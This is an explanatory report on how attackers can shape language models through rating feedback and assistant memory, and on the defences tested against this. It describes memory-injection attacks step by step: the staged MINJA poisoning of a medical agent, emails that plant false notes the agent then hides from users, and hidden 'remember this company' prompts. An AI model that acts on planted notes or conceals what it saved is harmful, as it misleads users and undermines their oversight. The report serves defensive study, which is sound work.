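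Huang and colleagues told the site about the problem in August 2024, and Min and colleagues did in September. The site already had protection against bots, limits on how fast people could vote and checks for malicious users. It worked with Huang's team on further defences and began to add reCAPTCHA and a login. Huang and colleagues estimated that an attack would cost about $440 without any defences, nearly all of it for building the classifier. In their January 2025 paper, the site said it was not aware of any attempt to manipulate the ranking. Both teams ran their attacks on copies of past votes, so neither tested the site's defences in practice.

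The Arena studies give a better idea than *LLM Hypnosis* does of how many votes an attacker needs, because they used the site's real voting records and its scoring method. But they are less useful for judging how easily ratings can change a model, because every vote the site accepts affects its ranking, while a chatbot's developer may train on only a small part of the ratings it receives. Arena votes could still affect training indirectly. The site has published some of them, including the set that Fleisig and colleagues used, and a developer who trained on them would also train on any malicious ones.

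### Has anyone attacked a commercial model this way?

No one has publicly documented an attacker changing a commercial language model through its ratings. The GPT-4o episode suggests that ratings can affect such a model, but those ratings came from ordinary users. The closest real attacks are the spammers' false "not spam" reports to Gmail.

Attackers have also influenced language models without rating buttons, by planting text in their training data. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a policy report on hidden changes to AI systems, says that such attacks are already happening. Its example is a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator, who placed malicious text in public code repositories. The Chinese model DeepSeek R1 was trained on this text, and users could then get around its safety rules. For many purposes, this attack is easier than one through rating buttons, because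 the attacker can write the text directly instead of persuading a model to produce it.

The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that nobody has tried. Outsiders can't see which ratings a company trains on, and a company that found an attack might not announce it. Hilel and colleagues contacted major AI companies about their findings, but it is not publicly known whether the attack would work on those companies' products.

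A successful attack could also be hard to recognise. Chatbots make false statements even when nobody attacks them, so a user who was told something untrue about a small company would probably assume it was an ordinary mistake. The chatbot's developer would have to find the ratings behind the statement to learn that it came from an attack.

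## How does an assistant's memory give outsiders lasting influence?

An attacker may need only one saved note to influence a person's assistant, whereas an attacker who tries to change a model through its ratings may have to add hundreds of them to the training data. The assistant rereads the note in later conversations, long after the user has closed the page or email it came from. Companies have already tried to plant notes that promote them, and in experiments a single email or document was often enough to plant a false one.

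### From conversation to note and back

In the first version of ChatGPT's memory, the model saved notes with a tool called "bio". The text it sent to this tool then appeared in its input in future conversations (Willison, 2024). According to the security company Tenable, memory was on by default, and the model saved a note when the user asked or when something seemed important. OpenAI added the notes to the system prompt, the standing instructions a model reads before the user's first message. A note there sits alongside the developer's text, even if its content came from a stranger's web page.

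ChatGPT's memory now depends less on separate notes. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes a background process, introduced in April 2025, that reads past chats and selects what to remember. In June 2026, OpenAI began rolling out a memory system built on this process. If a user mentions a July trip to Singapore, the process can later update the memory to show that the trip has happened. Users no longer have to ask ChatGPT to remember things, but they may find it harder to tell when it has saved a particular fact.

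Other assistants store their notes differently. OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can handle its owner's email and files, keeps them in ordinary text files. Mem0, a memory system that developers can add to an agent, uses a database.

The assistant then has to retrieve the right notes. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) tested three ways of doing this. The system can put every note into the model's input, have a second model choose the relevant ones, or search for notes that resemble the user's question. The search converts each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers, and returns the closest matches. A planted note about cloud providers is therefore most likely to be retrieved when the user asks about cloud providers, which is when it can do the most harm.

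A saved note changes only the model's input, not its weights. A false note in ChatGPT affects only one account, but some agents keep a single store of past tasks for all their users, so a false record from an attacker can affect other users.

### Buttons that ask an assistant to remember a company

In February 2026, Microsoft reported that companies were trying to add themselves to assistants' memories through "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites. Most major assistants accept links that contain a prompt. When someone clicks such a link, the assistant opens with the prompt already in the input box, and in the cases Microsoft described, the prompt ran automatically. The prompts behind these buttons asked the assistant for a summary and also told it to remember the company, typically as a trusted source for future conversations.

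Microsoft's researchers spent 60 days reviewing AI-related links in email traffic. They found 50 distinct prompts of this kind from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including health, finance and legal services. All the companies were real businesses, and one sold security products. Besides the request for trust, some prompts included a whole paragraph of marketing copy for the assistant to store, with product features and selling points.

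Setting up such a button took little skill. Microsoft traced the practice to free tools, including the software package CiteMET, which supplies code for the buttons. Promoters describe the tools as a way to "build presence in AI memory", much as companies have long tried to rise in search results. Some of the 31 companies may have seen this as ordinary marketing, even though a person who clicks a button marked "Summarize" has not agreed to take the company's advice for months afterwards.

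Microsoft's study counted attempts but did not measure how many succeeded. Microsoft did not report how many people clicked the links or what their assistants stored, so the 50 prompts could have produced thousands of saved notes or almost none. The company said that effectiveness varied by assistant and over time, and that in multiple cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour that people had reported in its own assistant, Copilot. Its warning that "Your AI assistant may already be compromised" goes further than this evidence. However, the researchers looked only at links in emails, so they would have missed any button whose link nobody had emailed.

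Microsoft's examples of harm are also hypothetical. In one, a finance chief clicks a summary button on a company's blog, and weeks later the assistant recommends that company for a contract worth millions. Microsoft suggests that an assistant told to trust a website might also trust strangers' comments on it, but it didn't report testing this.

Unlike most prompt injection, these links deliver text to the assistant as the user's own message, so a model that has learned to ignore instructions in web pages could still obey it. A developer could deal with this by treating a prompt from a link as outside material until the user has read it and pressed send.

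### The 2024 attacks on ChatGPT

Soon after ChatGPT's memory feature appeared, researchers showed that outsiders could write to it. Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, described three routes in Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT*: a document in a connected Google Drive, an uploaded image and a web page. In the Google Drive test, ChatGPT saved each bullet point in the document as a separate memory. ChatGPT at first refused to save anything from the web page, and Rehberger could only sometimes get around this. He also found that outside text could make ChatGPT delete all its memories.

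ChatGPT displayed "Memory updated" when it saved something, and the user could click the notice to see the change, so an attentive user could have caught the attack. Rehberger reported the problem to OpenAI in May 2024, and the company closed the report as a model safety issue rather than a security vulnerability.

Rehberger then showed in Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)* that one planted memory could make the ChatGPT app for Mac send both sides of every later conversation to an attacker's server. The data left the app through the address of an image, like the data that PromptArmor later leaked from OpenAI's log viewer. OpenAI fixed the leak in September 2024, so attackers could no longer read the user's chats this way. But Rehberger noted that websites and documents could still write to ChatGPT's memory, which meant an attacker could still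 plant a false fact.

### Memory that many users share

*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that learn from a shared record of past tasks. When such an agent gets a new question, it looks up a few similar past ones and follows the reasoning it used for them. The attacker was an ordinary user who could ask questions and read the answers but could not edit the record.

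In one test, the attacker wanted the agent to fetch patient B's data whenever someone asked about patient A. The attack, called MINJA, worked in stages:

1. The attacker asked an ordinary question about patient A and added a false explanation of why the agent should look under patient B.
2. The agent accepted the explanation, and the system stored the question together with the agent's reasoning.
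3. The attacker asked again with less of the explanation. The agent found its earlier reasoning in the record and made the same mistake.
4. In the end, the record contained ordinary-looking questions with the wrong reasoning attached. When another user asked about patient A, the agent retrieved these and copied them.

The researchers tested this attack on a medical-records agent, a shopping agent and a question-answering agent, all based on GPT-4 or GPT-4o. On average, the agents produced the attacker's reasoning for 98.2% of the attack questions and later for 76.8% of the test questions, which stood in for questions from other users. The second rate ranged from 57% when the attacker swapped patients to 98.9% when the attacker swapped products in the GPT-4o shopping agent.

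The records in these tests started with at most four entries, which made the attack easier. The researchers then mixed 10 or 15 attack questions with 30 or 50 ordinary ones. In a further test on three pairs of patients, raising the number of ordinary questions from 25 to 100 cut the success rate from 68.9% to 31.1%. A busy hospital's record would be far larger, so the attack might do worse there. But the same change lowered the rate for the shopping agent only from 98.9% to 97.8%. More recently, *InjecMEM* (2026) reported a memory attack that needs only a single interaction.

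The agent in the shopping test stored a task only if the user was satisfied with the result, so an attacker could get the wrong purchase stored by approving it. A developer who uses approval to keep bad examples out of memory relies on the same kind of signal that a rating button collects.

ChatGPT's setting "Improve the model for everyone" lets OpenAI use users' data for training. Dong and colleagues misread it as letting users share their memories with one another. MINJA relies on shared memory, so it doesn't apply directly to ChatGPT's personal memory. Giving each user a separate memory store would block the attack unless the attacker took over the victim's account, but would leave each user's agent with fewer past tasks to learn from.

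### One document or email

Most personal assistants keep a separate memory for each user, so an attacker has to reach that memory through something the user asks the assistant to read. Pulipaka and colleagues tested this with 700 pairs, each with a realistic document and a false note about the user. In 500 pairs, the note concerned the user's preferences or beliefs, or how the assistant should behave in conversation. In the other 200, it was meant to change what an agent did, such as where it sent files. They hid the same type of instruction in every document, after using a second model to improve its wording by trial and error.

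GPT-5.5 saved 99.8% of the false notes about preferences and behaviour and 91.5% of those about actions, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved 64.2% and 6.5%, respectively. Notes that served a commercial purpose were among the easiest to plant, which suggests that the companies in Microsoft's study had chosen a kind of note that was likely to be saved.

After the note was saved, the researchers opened new conversations to check whether the system retrieved it and whether the model acted on it. When a second model chose which notes to retrieve, it retrieved notes about preferences and behaviour in 90–95% of conversations on a related subject and 3–8% of those on an unrelated one. When a related note was retrieved, it influenced 42–85% of conversations, depending on the model. The full attack, from document to changed behaviour, succeeded in 41–74% of related conversations and 3–66% of related agent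 tasks.

The researchers also tried 25 attacks by hand on each of three public websites. ChatGPT and Claude each saved the false note in 24 cases, and the Chinese assistant Kimi in 22. These results show that the problem exists in products people use, but they don't give an overall success rate, because the researchers chose attacks that had already worked in the laboratory.

An attack on an email assistant doesn't even require the victim to open a document. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell*, tested an attack called MemGhost, in which the attacker sends only one email to plant a false note in the assistant's memory. The researchers counted a success only if the agent saved the note, did not reveal this in its reply, and later acted on the note. They trained a small model to write the emails by having it practise on their own copy of a typical agent,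 then tested it on 56 false notes it had not seen.

| Model | Success when the agent checked email in the background | Success when the user asked it to check |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 91.1% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 87.5% | 75.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80.4% | 71.4% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 78.6% | 21.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 75.0% | 42.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 71.4% | 48.2% |

The practice made a great difference, since five simple attacks written by people never succeeded against GPT-5.4 or Claude Sonnet 4.6. So someone who just emails an agent and tells it to remember something will probably fail against a good model, but a skilled attacker with a trained model may well succeed.

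MiniMax did comparatively well with a user present because a fault often put its private reasoning into its replies, where the user could read about the false note. It still saved the note in 98.2% of those tests. Zhang and colleagues point out that models that reveal less as they work may hide such an attack better.

In *When Agents Remember Too Much*, Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) got similar results with GhostWriter, an attack they delivered by email or calendar invitation. They tested it in 16 scenarios on five memory systems, each with four models: Llama 3.1 8B, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek V4 Flash. In one scenario, the attacker sends an email claiming that a colleague has a new address. The agent stores this, and when the user later asks it to write to the colleague, it sends the message to the attacker.

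About 98% of the false notes got into memory, and the agents acted on about 60%. The share saved is high because these systems save nearly everything they process. How often the agents acted on false notes varied with how the system used its memory. ExpeL, which treats memories as examples of past work rather than as facts, had the lowest rates, down to 28% with Llama.

Neither email attack had to get past a spam filter, which would stop some real attempts. The models are also no longer the newest, since OpenAI has released GPT-6 Astra. But three research teams found the same weakness in many combinations of model and memory system, so it is unlikely to be a fault in one product.

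### Asking before saving

An assistant could ask the user before it saves a note. Rehberger recommended in 2024 letting users decide before an assistant acts on untrusted material, and Zhang and colleagues recommend confirmation for sensitive notes. Neither measured how well asking the user works.

The nearest evidence comes from a test in which Zhang and colleagues had the user add one sentence to the prompt, asking the agent to report what it had checked and done. With GPT-5.4 on OpenClaw, MemGhost's success rate fell from 75.0% to 1.8%. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, it fell from 48.2% to 23.2%. The effect is large, although in their abstract they say only that the attack remains effective against defences. GPT-5.4 still saved the false note in 68% of these tests, but it usually reported the note, so the user could delete it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved the note in 34% of tests and left about two-thirds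 of those notes out of its report.

Asking the user to confirm a memory would be particularly useful against the summary buttons. If the assistant asked "Remember this company as a trusted source?", the user would see the part of the prompt that the button had hidden. Confirmation would be less useful against GhostWriter's false address, because colleagues do change addresses and a busy user might agree.

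Asking users to approve every note would interrupt them often. OpenAI built its background memory partly so that people would not have to say what they wanted ChatGPT to remember, and asking about every note would undo that. People who see such questions all day may also stop reading them. When an agent checks email in the background, the user isn't there to answer, so the agent would have to hold new notes until the user came back. A developer could reduce the interruptions by asking only about notes that come from outside material or that affect money, contacts or trusted sources.

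### Recording where a note came from

An assistant that records the source of each note can treat a user's statement differently from a claim in a stranger's email. Torres and colleagues built this into AM-Sentry, a defence that uses other models to check notes before the agent saves them and again before it uses them.

In its strictest form, AM-Sentry scores each proposed note from 0 to 1 on seven points. It rejects the note at once if the score for harmlessness is below 0.6. Otherwise it calculates:

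score = 0.6 × C + 0.4 × N

C is the average of the source and sensitivity scores, where a sensitivity score of 1 means the note involves no sensitive data. N is the average of four other scores, such as whether the note can be verified and whether it contradicts existing memories. AM-Sentry rejects any note that scores below 0.4 and passes the rest to a second model, which looks for signs that an attacker has manipulated the first model.

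The formula gives the source little weight. An email from an unknown outsider gets 0 for source, but if it scores 1 on everything else, C is 0.5, N is 1 and the total is 0.7, well above the limit. A stranger's note can therefore pass this stage if it looks harmless and useful, and a careful attacker would write it that way. *MemSentry* (2026) proposes a firmer approach, in which fixed rules about authority apply regardless of a note's risk score.

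AM-Sentry nevertheless worked well in the tests. With the three stronger models, the strictest check let in 15% of the false notes on average. When Torres and colleagues added the second check, at the point of use, the attack succeeded less than 12% of the time. Llama, the weakest model, let in 77% at the first check, but the second cut the attack's success rate to 20%. Ordinary filters did much worse on the same emails. One that asked ChatGPT to look for prompt injection caught 85% of the emails written as commands but only 6% of those that politely stated a false fact.

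To measure the drawbacks, the researchers gave the agents a simulated working week of emails and meetings and tested what they remembered. For the memory system they discuss in detail, scores for matching the right answer fell by at most 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, except with Llama, which also rejected many legitimate notes in some versions. This loss is small, but five simulated days may not include many of the unusual messages that a real office depends on.

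Torres and colleagues did not test AM-Sentry against attackers who knew about it, which is a serious gap because attackers can adapt. *MemPoison* (2026), a set of tests for memory attacks, found that existing checks that run when a memory is saved are much less effective against anything more complicated than a directly planted falsehood.

### Keeping outside content out of memory

A developer could go further and prevent web pages, files and emails from writing to memory. OpenAI has tried partial versions of this. It gave web browsing to a separate model that could not see the user's memories, but Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT “Command Memories” Injection via SearchGPT* reported that outside text could still reach the memories. OpenAI also barred ChatGPT from using memory in a chat where it had already used connected apps. Radware's *ZombieAgent* found that this barrier was incomplete, and OpenAI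 fixed the vulnerability in December 2025.

Telling the model to ignore such content is easier than building a complete barrier, and Pulipaka and colleagues measured how well this works. In one defence, a program improved the wording of the instruction. In the other, they combined a simpler instruction with markers around all outside text. They tested each defence against the original attack and against a version adapted to that defence. The table gives the share of false notes about preferences and behaviour that each model saved.

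| Model | No defence | Improved instruction | Same, adapted attack | Instruction and markers | Same, adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 0.0% | 2.6% | 16.0% | 26.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 1.2% | 15.2% | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 6.2% | 64.6% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
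| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.2% | 0.4% | 25.2% | 68.2% | 56.4% |

The improved instruction appears to work for every model against the original attack, but it isn't enough to protect Kimi or DeepSeek against the adapted one. Under the adapted attack, the best defence also depends on the model, since GPT-5.5 did better with markers and GPT-5.4 did better without them. A developer would have to repeat such tests with every new model, using attacks designed for the defence in place.

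The models with improved instructions still saved notes when the user directly asked them to. Cases where the useful fact is in outside content are harder. People connect an assistant to their email so that it will know about a new deadline or a changed flight, but other people write those messages. If the assistant can't save anything from them, the user has to type in each change. A possible compromise is to let the assistant look up the email again when it needs the date, without storing the date as a fact about the user. A false email could still mislead the assistant, but only until the email was deleted.

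### Letting users inspect and delete notes

Some false notes will get through any of these defences, so users also need a way to find them. OpenAI says ChatGPT tells users when it saves or updates a saved memory. On some accounts, a list called "Sources" under an answer can show which past chat, saved memory, file or email influenced it. Someone who gets an odd recommendation could use the list to trace it to a note they never wrote. OpenAI warns that the list may not show everything that shaped the answer.

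The move to background memory makes inspection harder because ChatGPT's summary page gives only a general view of what it remembers and can leave out details. In *Memory Summary should not replace Saved Memories*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, one user objects that people could check and delete separate notes one at a time, while a summary mixes facts with the assistant's interpretation. An attacker's sentence would also be easier to spot in a list than in a paragraph about the user's interests. OpenAI lets some users switch back to the list.

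Microsoft advises people to look through their assistant's memories, delete any they don't recognise, and consider clearing the whole memory after clicking a suspicious link. Clearing it also removes everything useful, so few people are likely to do it often. Zhang and colleagues assume that users don't routinely look at their agent's memory, which seems realistic for an agent that stores its memory in files on a server.

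People can also prevent some notes from being saved. A temporary chat in ChatGPT neither creates nor updates memories, so it is a safer place to open a document from a stranger. But the user has to recognise the risk beforehand, and has no chance to do so when an agent reads email in the background.

### When notes and past tasks become training data

Memory is an unusual data-collection feature because it exists mainly for personalisation. If a note stays in one account, the user benefits and the developer learns nothing from it. The developer can't simply collect less to reduce the exposure, as it could with ratings, because the user would get a worse assistant. A shared store of past tasks is more like the other features, since the system uses what it gathers from some people to serve others.

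The distinction weakens when the developer also trains on what the assistant remembers. OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* mentioned this possibility when memory launched in 2024. OpenAI's training setting also covers the tasks people give to Codex, its coding tool, and a separate setting controls training on the full environments in which Codex works.

Training on planted notes could let them affect people who never clicked the button or received the email. One note would be very unlikely to do this, but a popular button could plant the same sentence in thousands of accounts. These accounts would belong to real people with ordinary histories, so a check for fake accounts would not flag them. A developer might think that thousands of users had independently decided to trust the same company.

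No one has publicly documented this happening, and OpenAI does not explain how it uses memories in training. It may filter them heavily, or use them mostly to teach the model when a remembered fact is relevant. OpenAI describes a test that rewards a model for correctly using the information it has about the user. Training a model to rely more on its memories could also make it rely more on false ones, unless some of the training examples contain memories it should ignore.

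A planted note can influence a model even if the developer excludes all notes from training, because the note also affects later conversations, which can become training data. If an assistant recommends a company because of a false note and the user gives the answer a thumbs-up, the record looks like a good recommendation to a satisfied user. The developer could recognise the problem only if the record also showed which notes the model had read before it answered.

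## How can a developer learn from users without learning from attackers?

A developer can make attacks through feedback harder and catch careless attackers, but no defence that researchers have tested can reliably stop an attacker who behaves like an ordinary user most of the time. Several common recommendations are supported only by reasoning and have not been tested.

### What fifty accounts cost

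A developer can limit how many examples each account contributes to training. Suppose an attack needs 250 examples, the number of poisoned documents that worked in the experiments by Souly and colleagues. If each account may contribute at most five, the attacker needs 50 accounts, which is a small Sybil attack.

Huang and colleagues give a general formula for the cost of such attacks in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*:

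cost = ⌈N / m⌉ × a + N × c + d

- N is the number of ratings or votes the attacker needs, and m is the most that one account may submit. The brackets mean that the result is rounded up.
- a is the price of an account.
- c is the price of each action, such as paying a service to solve a CAPTCHA.
- d covers one-off costs, such as building software to recognise a model's answers.

For someone who only presses rating buttons, c and d may be close to zero, so nearly all the cost is in the accounts. Many services require a code sent to a phone number, and sellers offer these codes in bulk. According to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*, the average price of one verification in the year to July 2025 was $0.26 in the United States and $4.93 in Japan. At those prices, 250 examples would cost:

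| Cap per account | Accounts needed | Cost at the US price | Cost at the Japanese price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 250 | $65.00 | $1,232.50 |
| 5 | 50 | $13.00 | $246.50 |
| 25 | 10 | $2.60 | $49.30 |
| 100 | 3 | $0.78 | $14.79 |

The real cost would be higher because some verifications fail. When the Cambridge researchers tried to verify fake US Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with one large seller and over 90% of the time with another. At 21%, an attacker would need about 238 attempts to get 50 accounts, which would cost about $62 if the seller charged for failures too. That is still cheap, so a cap of five won't deter anyone with a serious motive unless accounts are also hard to get. Spammers who hijack real people's accounts, as they did with webmail, avoid these prices.

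Developers can make attacks harder by requiring users to log in through an established email or social media account. Most honest users already have one, so this adds no burden for them, but Huang and colleagues warn that people may use a site differently once they are no longer anonymous.

The cap also discards honest data. If 900 honest users give two ratings each and another 100 give 50 each, a cap of five cuts their total from 6,800 ratings to 2,300. All the lost ratings come from the most active users, who may know the product's faults best. If an attacker then buys 50 accounts and submits five false ratings from each, those 250 ratings make up about 10% of the data, compared with under 4% if honest users' ratings weren't capped. Huang and colleagues suggest basing the cap on honest users' activity, for example by setting it at the median, which would leave at least half of them unaffected.

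The cap also gives more protection if the developer applies it before sampling the ratings. If the developer accepts five ratings per account and then picks one in a hundred for training, an attacker has to submit about 25,000 ratings from 5,000 accounts to get 250 into the training data. If the developer samples first and applies the cap afterwards, each account can submit hundreds of ratings, and the attacker needs little more than 50 accounts.

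### Asking randomly chosen users

A developer could also ignore volunteers and ask randomly chosen users for ratings. *Gaming Consensus* (2026) examines this idea for Community Notes, the feature of the social network X in which users rate notes attached to misleading posts. In one worked example, an attacker pays $30 for accounts and $0.50 for votes to manipulate a note. If the system sampled only 1% of users, the attacker would need 100 times as many accounts. Nobody tested this calculation on the live system.

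For a chatbot, the developer would have to invite random accounts to rate answers, rather than request ratings on random answers, because if a rating button appeared after a random 1% of answers, an attacker could keep sending prompts from one account until it appeared. Random invitations lose reports from uninvited users who notice a rare fault. *Gaming Consensus* warns that some defences that make attacks harder may also slow the system down.

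### Discarding answers that the prompt dictates

Hilel and colleagues' coin-flip prompts contain the false sentence that the attacker wants the model to learn. A developer could discard any rated answer whose main claim already appears in the prompt. This rule would also catch the versions about random bits and games, which a search for "flip a coin" would miss. Hilel and colleagues call for better ways to clean feedback data but do not test any.

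Such a rule would also remove useful ratings. Someone who asks a chatbot to correct a paragraph gets most of their own words back, and a developer of a writing assistant would want to know whether they liked the result. The rule would also miss attacks in which the attacker doesn't dictate the response. If a model sometimes writes insecure code in response to ordinary requests, an attacker can make those requests and upvote the insecure answers.

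Chatbot Arena removes duplicate prompts, according to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025). Huang and colleagues estimated that rejecting reused prompts would cost an attacker about $2.20 per prompt, because the attacker would have to train new software to recognise the target model's answer to each one. At that rate, the 45,000 prompts in one of their simulated attacks would cost about $99,000. Someone attacking a chatbot through its rating buttons already knows which model wrote the answer, so they could get around the same rule just by rewording the prompt.

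### Meta's experiments with trolls

Ju, Xu and colleagues at Meta (2022), in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, simulated a crowd of honest "helpers" and malicious "trolls" to test whether software could find the trolls' contributions. They trained a small classifier to label messages as safe or unsafe. Each simulated user supplied about ten labeled messages, so the training set of only 200 messages represented about 20 users.

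The messages came from paid workers in an earlier study. Half were ordinary and half were deliberately difficult, such as insults without swear words. The researchers created six kinds of troll:

- An ordinary troll sent ordinary messages and gave 80% of them the wrong label.
- A master troll did the same with difficult messages.
- A lazy troll sent ordinary messages and labelled 80% of them at random.
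- A safe troll marked every message as safe.
- An unsafe troll marked every message as unsafe.
- A gaslight troll sent only difficult, unsafe messages and marked them all as safe.

To check individual messages, the researchers divided the training data into several parts. They trained a model on all but one part, used it to predict the labels in the remaining part, and repeated this for each part. They then removed every message whose label differed from the prediction.

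One filter counted all the times each user's labels disagreed with the predictions, and removed everything from users above a certain limit. A combined filter first removed the worst users, then the doubtful messages from everyone else.

The researchers also tried a softer method that scored each message:

score = α × f + (1 − α) × g

Here f is the probability the model gives to the user's label, g is the average of f over the user's other messages, and α sets the balance between them. Suppose α is 0.5 and f is 0.6. If the user's other labels average 0.9, the message scores 0.75, but if they average 0.2, it scores 0.4. A cutoff of 0.5 would keep the message in the first case and remove it in the second, even though f is the same in both.

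The table shows the classifier's error rate on clean test messages, with safe and unsafe messages counting equally. Half the users were trolls, except in the first column of results.

| Filter | No trolls | Ordinary | Master | Safe | Unsafe | Lazy | Gaslight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 31% | 29% | 21% | 22% | 16% | 21% |
| Single messages | 5% | 19% | 18% | 20% | 21% | 8% | 31% |
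| Whole users | 6% | 23% | 23% | 20% | 21% | 13% | 38% |
| Users, then messages | 5% | 12% | 11% | 10% | 10% | 8% | 28% |
| Soft score | 4% | 15% | 14% | 17% | 21% | 9% | 30% |
| Perfect removal | 4% | 8% | 5% | 6% | 5% | 6% | 5% |

With ordinary trolls present, the combined filter cut the error rate from 31% to 12%, close to the 8% that perfect removal achieved. With no trolls, it raised the error rate only from 4% to 5%.

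Ju and colleagues' conclusion that user-based methods work best holds only for those that also check single messages. Removing all of a user's data worked less well against ordinary trolls than checking single messages, because it also discarded the labels those trolls had got right. The filter that combined both methods found 83% of the ordinary trolls' bad examples, but 46% of what it removed was good data.

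All these filters raised the error rate with gaslight trolls, from 21% to between 28% and 38%. Ju and colleagues suspect this was partly because there were no correctly labelled messages of the same difficult kind. This is the most worrying result for a chatbot's developer, because the gaslight troll is the type most like an attacker who upvotes false answers about the invented "wag", a subject on which no honest user has rated any answers.

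Few large products would have as many trolls as helpers, as the experiment did, so a filter would have less damage to prevent. But a small minority of attackers would also be harder to find, especially if each account had only a short record. A cap of five examples per account makes this worse if the filter sees only those five. A developer can avoid that problem by judging each user on all their ratings and training on no more than five of them.

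### The check on BlenderBot 3

Ju and colleagues then tried the method on conversations with BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta opened to adults in the United States. As Shuster, Xu and colleagues explain in *BlenderBot 3* (2022), users could give each message a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and a thumbs-down opened a list of reasons, such as "Rude / Inappropriate". Meta planned to train on this feedback in large batches rather than during conversations, which left time to filter it.

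Paid workers judged 31% of users' messages to be of poor quality, and 42% of those to be rude or inappropriate. For the test, three workers judged each of 527 messages from 81 conversations. The researchers scored the messages with an existing safety classifier, first one at a time and then together with the same user's other messages. Including the other messages made it easier to find the poor-quality ones.

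This suggests that people who send one bad message tend to send others. It doesn't show that the filter can detect false ratings, because the workers judged users' messages and not their thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. The team also didn't test whether training a chatbot on the filtered conversations would improve it.

Shuster and colleagues said that Meta planned to use user-based filters on future training data. Meta did no major filtering in its later project with heart emojis, but it also used a helpfulness model, which Han and colleagues trained on expert annotators' choices between answers.

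### Filters that run for weeks

*Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) tested, without attackers, what happens when a model learns from its users repeatedly, so that one day's mistakes affect the next day's training. Ju and colleagues didn't test this. In Kongsilp's study, small Qwen3 models did shopping tasks for simulated users each day and trained each night on the attempts that a filter had accepted. The filter was a separate model that read the user's reaction. It stayed the same throughout, so the shopping model could not change how it was judged.

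One version of the filter classified polite resignation as approval, and three of its five runs collapsed after the first night's training. The next version first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. Four of its five runs stayed close to the ideal for two weeks, then slowly declined because there were too few training examples, although those examples were still clean. Across 97 two-week runs, models generally ended up worse when more of their training examples were failed attempts (rank correlation −0.81).

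In a separate customer-service test, the simulated customers couldn't see whether the model had done what they asked. The filter classified their reactions correctly, but in 80% of the examples it accepted, the customer had thanked the model for a task it had failed. An attacker could also easily fool a filter like this by calling a bad answer "perfect", because the filter would count that as clear approval without checking the assistant's work.

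### Watching for coordinated feedback

Zhang and colleagues, who described the hypothetical travel assistant that learned to favour a scam provider, recommend monitoring feedback for signs of automation, such as ratings that arrive in bursts or at fixed intervals, or a sudden rise in five-star ratings for one tool from a single region or range of internet addresses. They also suggest checking whether unsafe answers get unusually good ratings, which could catch individuals as well as organised groups. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) describes a real user who praised a model's answers after getting it to break its safety rules.

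Zhang and colleagues did not measure how many attacks such monitoring would catch. A patient attacker could avoid most of these signs. If 50 accounts each send five false ratings over two months, the developer receives about four a day. Honest users can also produce a burst of ratings, for example when an update makes a chatbot suddenly flatter everyone.

Huang and colleagues tested a way to detect suspicious voters on Chatbot Arena. They calculated how likely an honest user would be to cast a given set of votes, and flagged a voter if fewer than 1% of simulated honest users had votes at least as unusual. The method caught attackers who always supported their target but otherwise voted at random. Attackers who followed the public ranking in their other votes easily avoided detection.

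The researchers then tried publishing a slightly false ranking so that they could detect anyone who copied it. Larger changes to the ranking worked better but made it less useful to everyone else. Even if the model of honest voting were exact, a 1% limit on false positives would flag about 10,000 of every million honest users, so a developer shouldn't ban people on this evidence alone.

Fleisig and colleagues suggest looking for voters whose choices always help the same model. They warn that such voters are hard to detect if the attack is spread across a group, or if each attacker also casts some honest votes. X looks for accounts that repeatedly rate the same notes in the same way, and according to *Gaming Consensus*, a group becomes easier to detect each time it works together. A group that attacks once and then abandons its accounts leaves much less evidence.

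Community Notes has another protection that chatbots lack. When X displays a note as helpful, more people see it and rate it, and their ratings can reverse the result. Other users can't see a private conversation with a chatbot, so they can't correct a false rating.

Delaying the use of feedback would give a developer more time to find linked accounts and check suspicious claims. This should help most with false news, since a reported 9% fall in the S&P 500 is easy to disprove a month later. It helps less with claims about an invented animal, and it delays honest corrections. None of these studies measured how much protection a delay gives.

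### Giving some ratings less weight

A developer can also reduce the influence of doubtful examples without deciding who is an attacker. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) describes a way to do this for DPO, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The method calculates how much each pair would change the training if someone had swapped its two answers. The developer estimates K, the largest number of pairs an attacker could have swapped, then removes the K pairs with the greatest possible effect or gives them less weight.

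Suppose a dataset has 1,000 pairs and an attacker can swap ten of them. Swapping any of the ten most influential pairs changes the total training signal by 0.2, and swapping any other pair changes it by 0.05. If the developer keeps all the pairs, the attacker can change the average signal by up to 10 × 0.2 / 1,000, or 0.002. If the developer removes the ten most influential pairs as a defence, that limit falls to 10 × 0.05 / 990, or about 0.0005.

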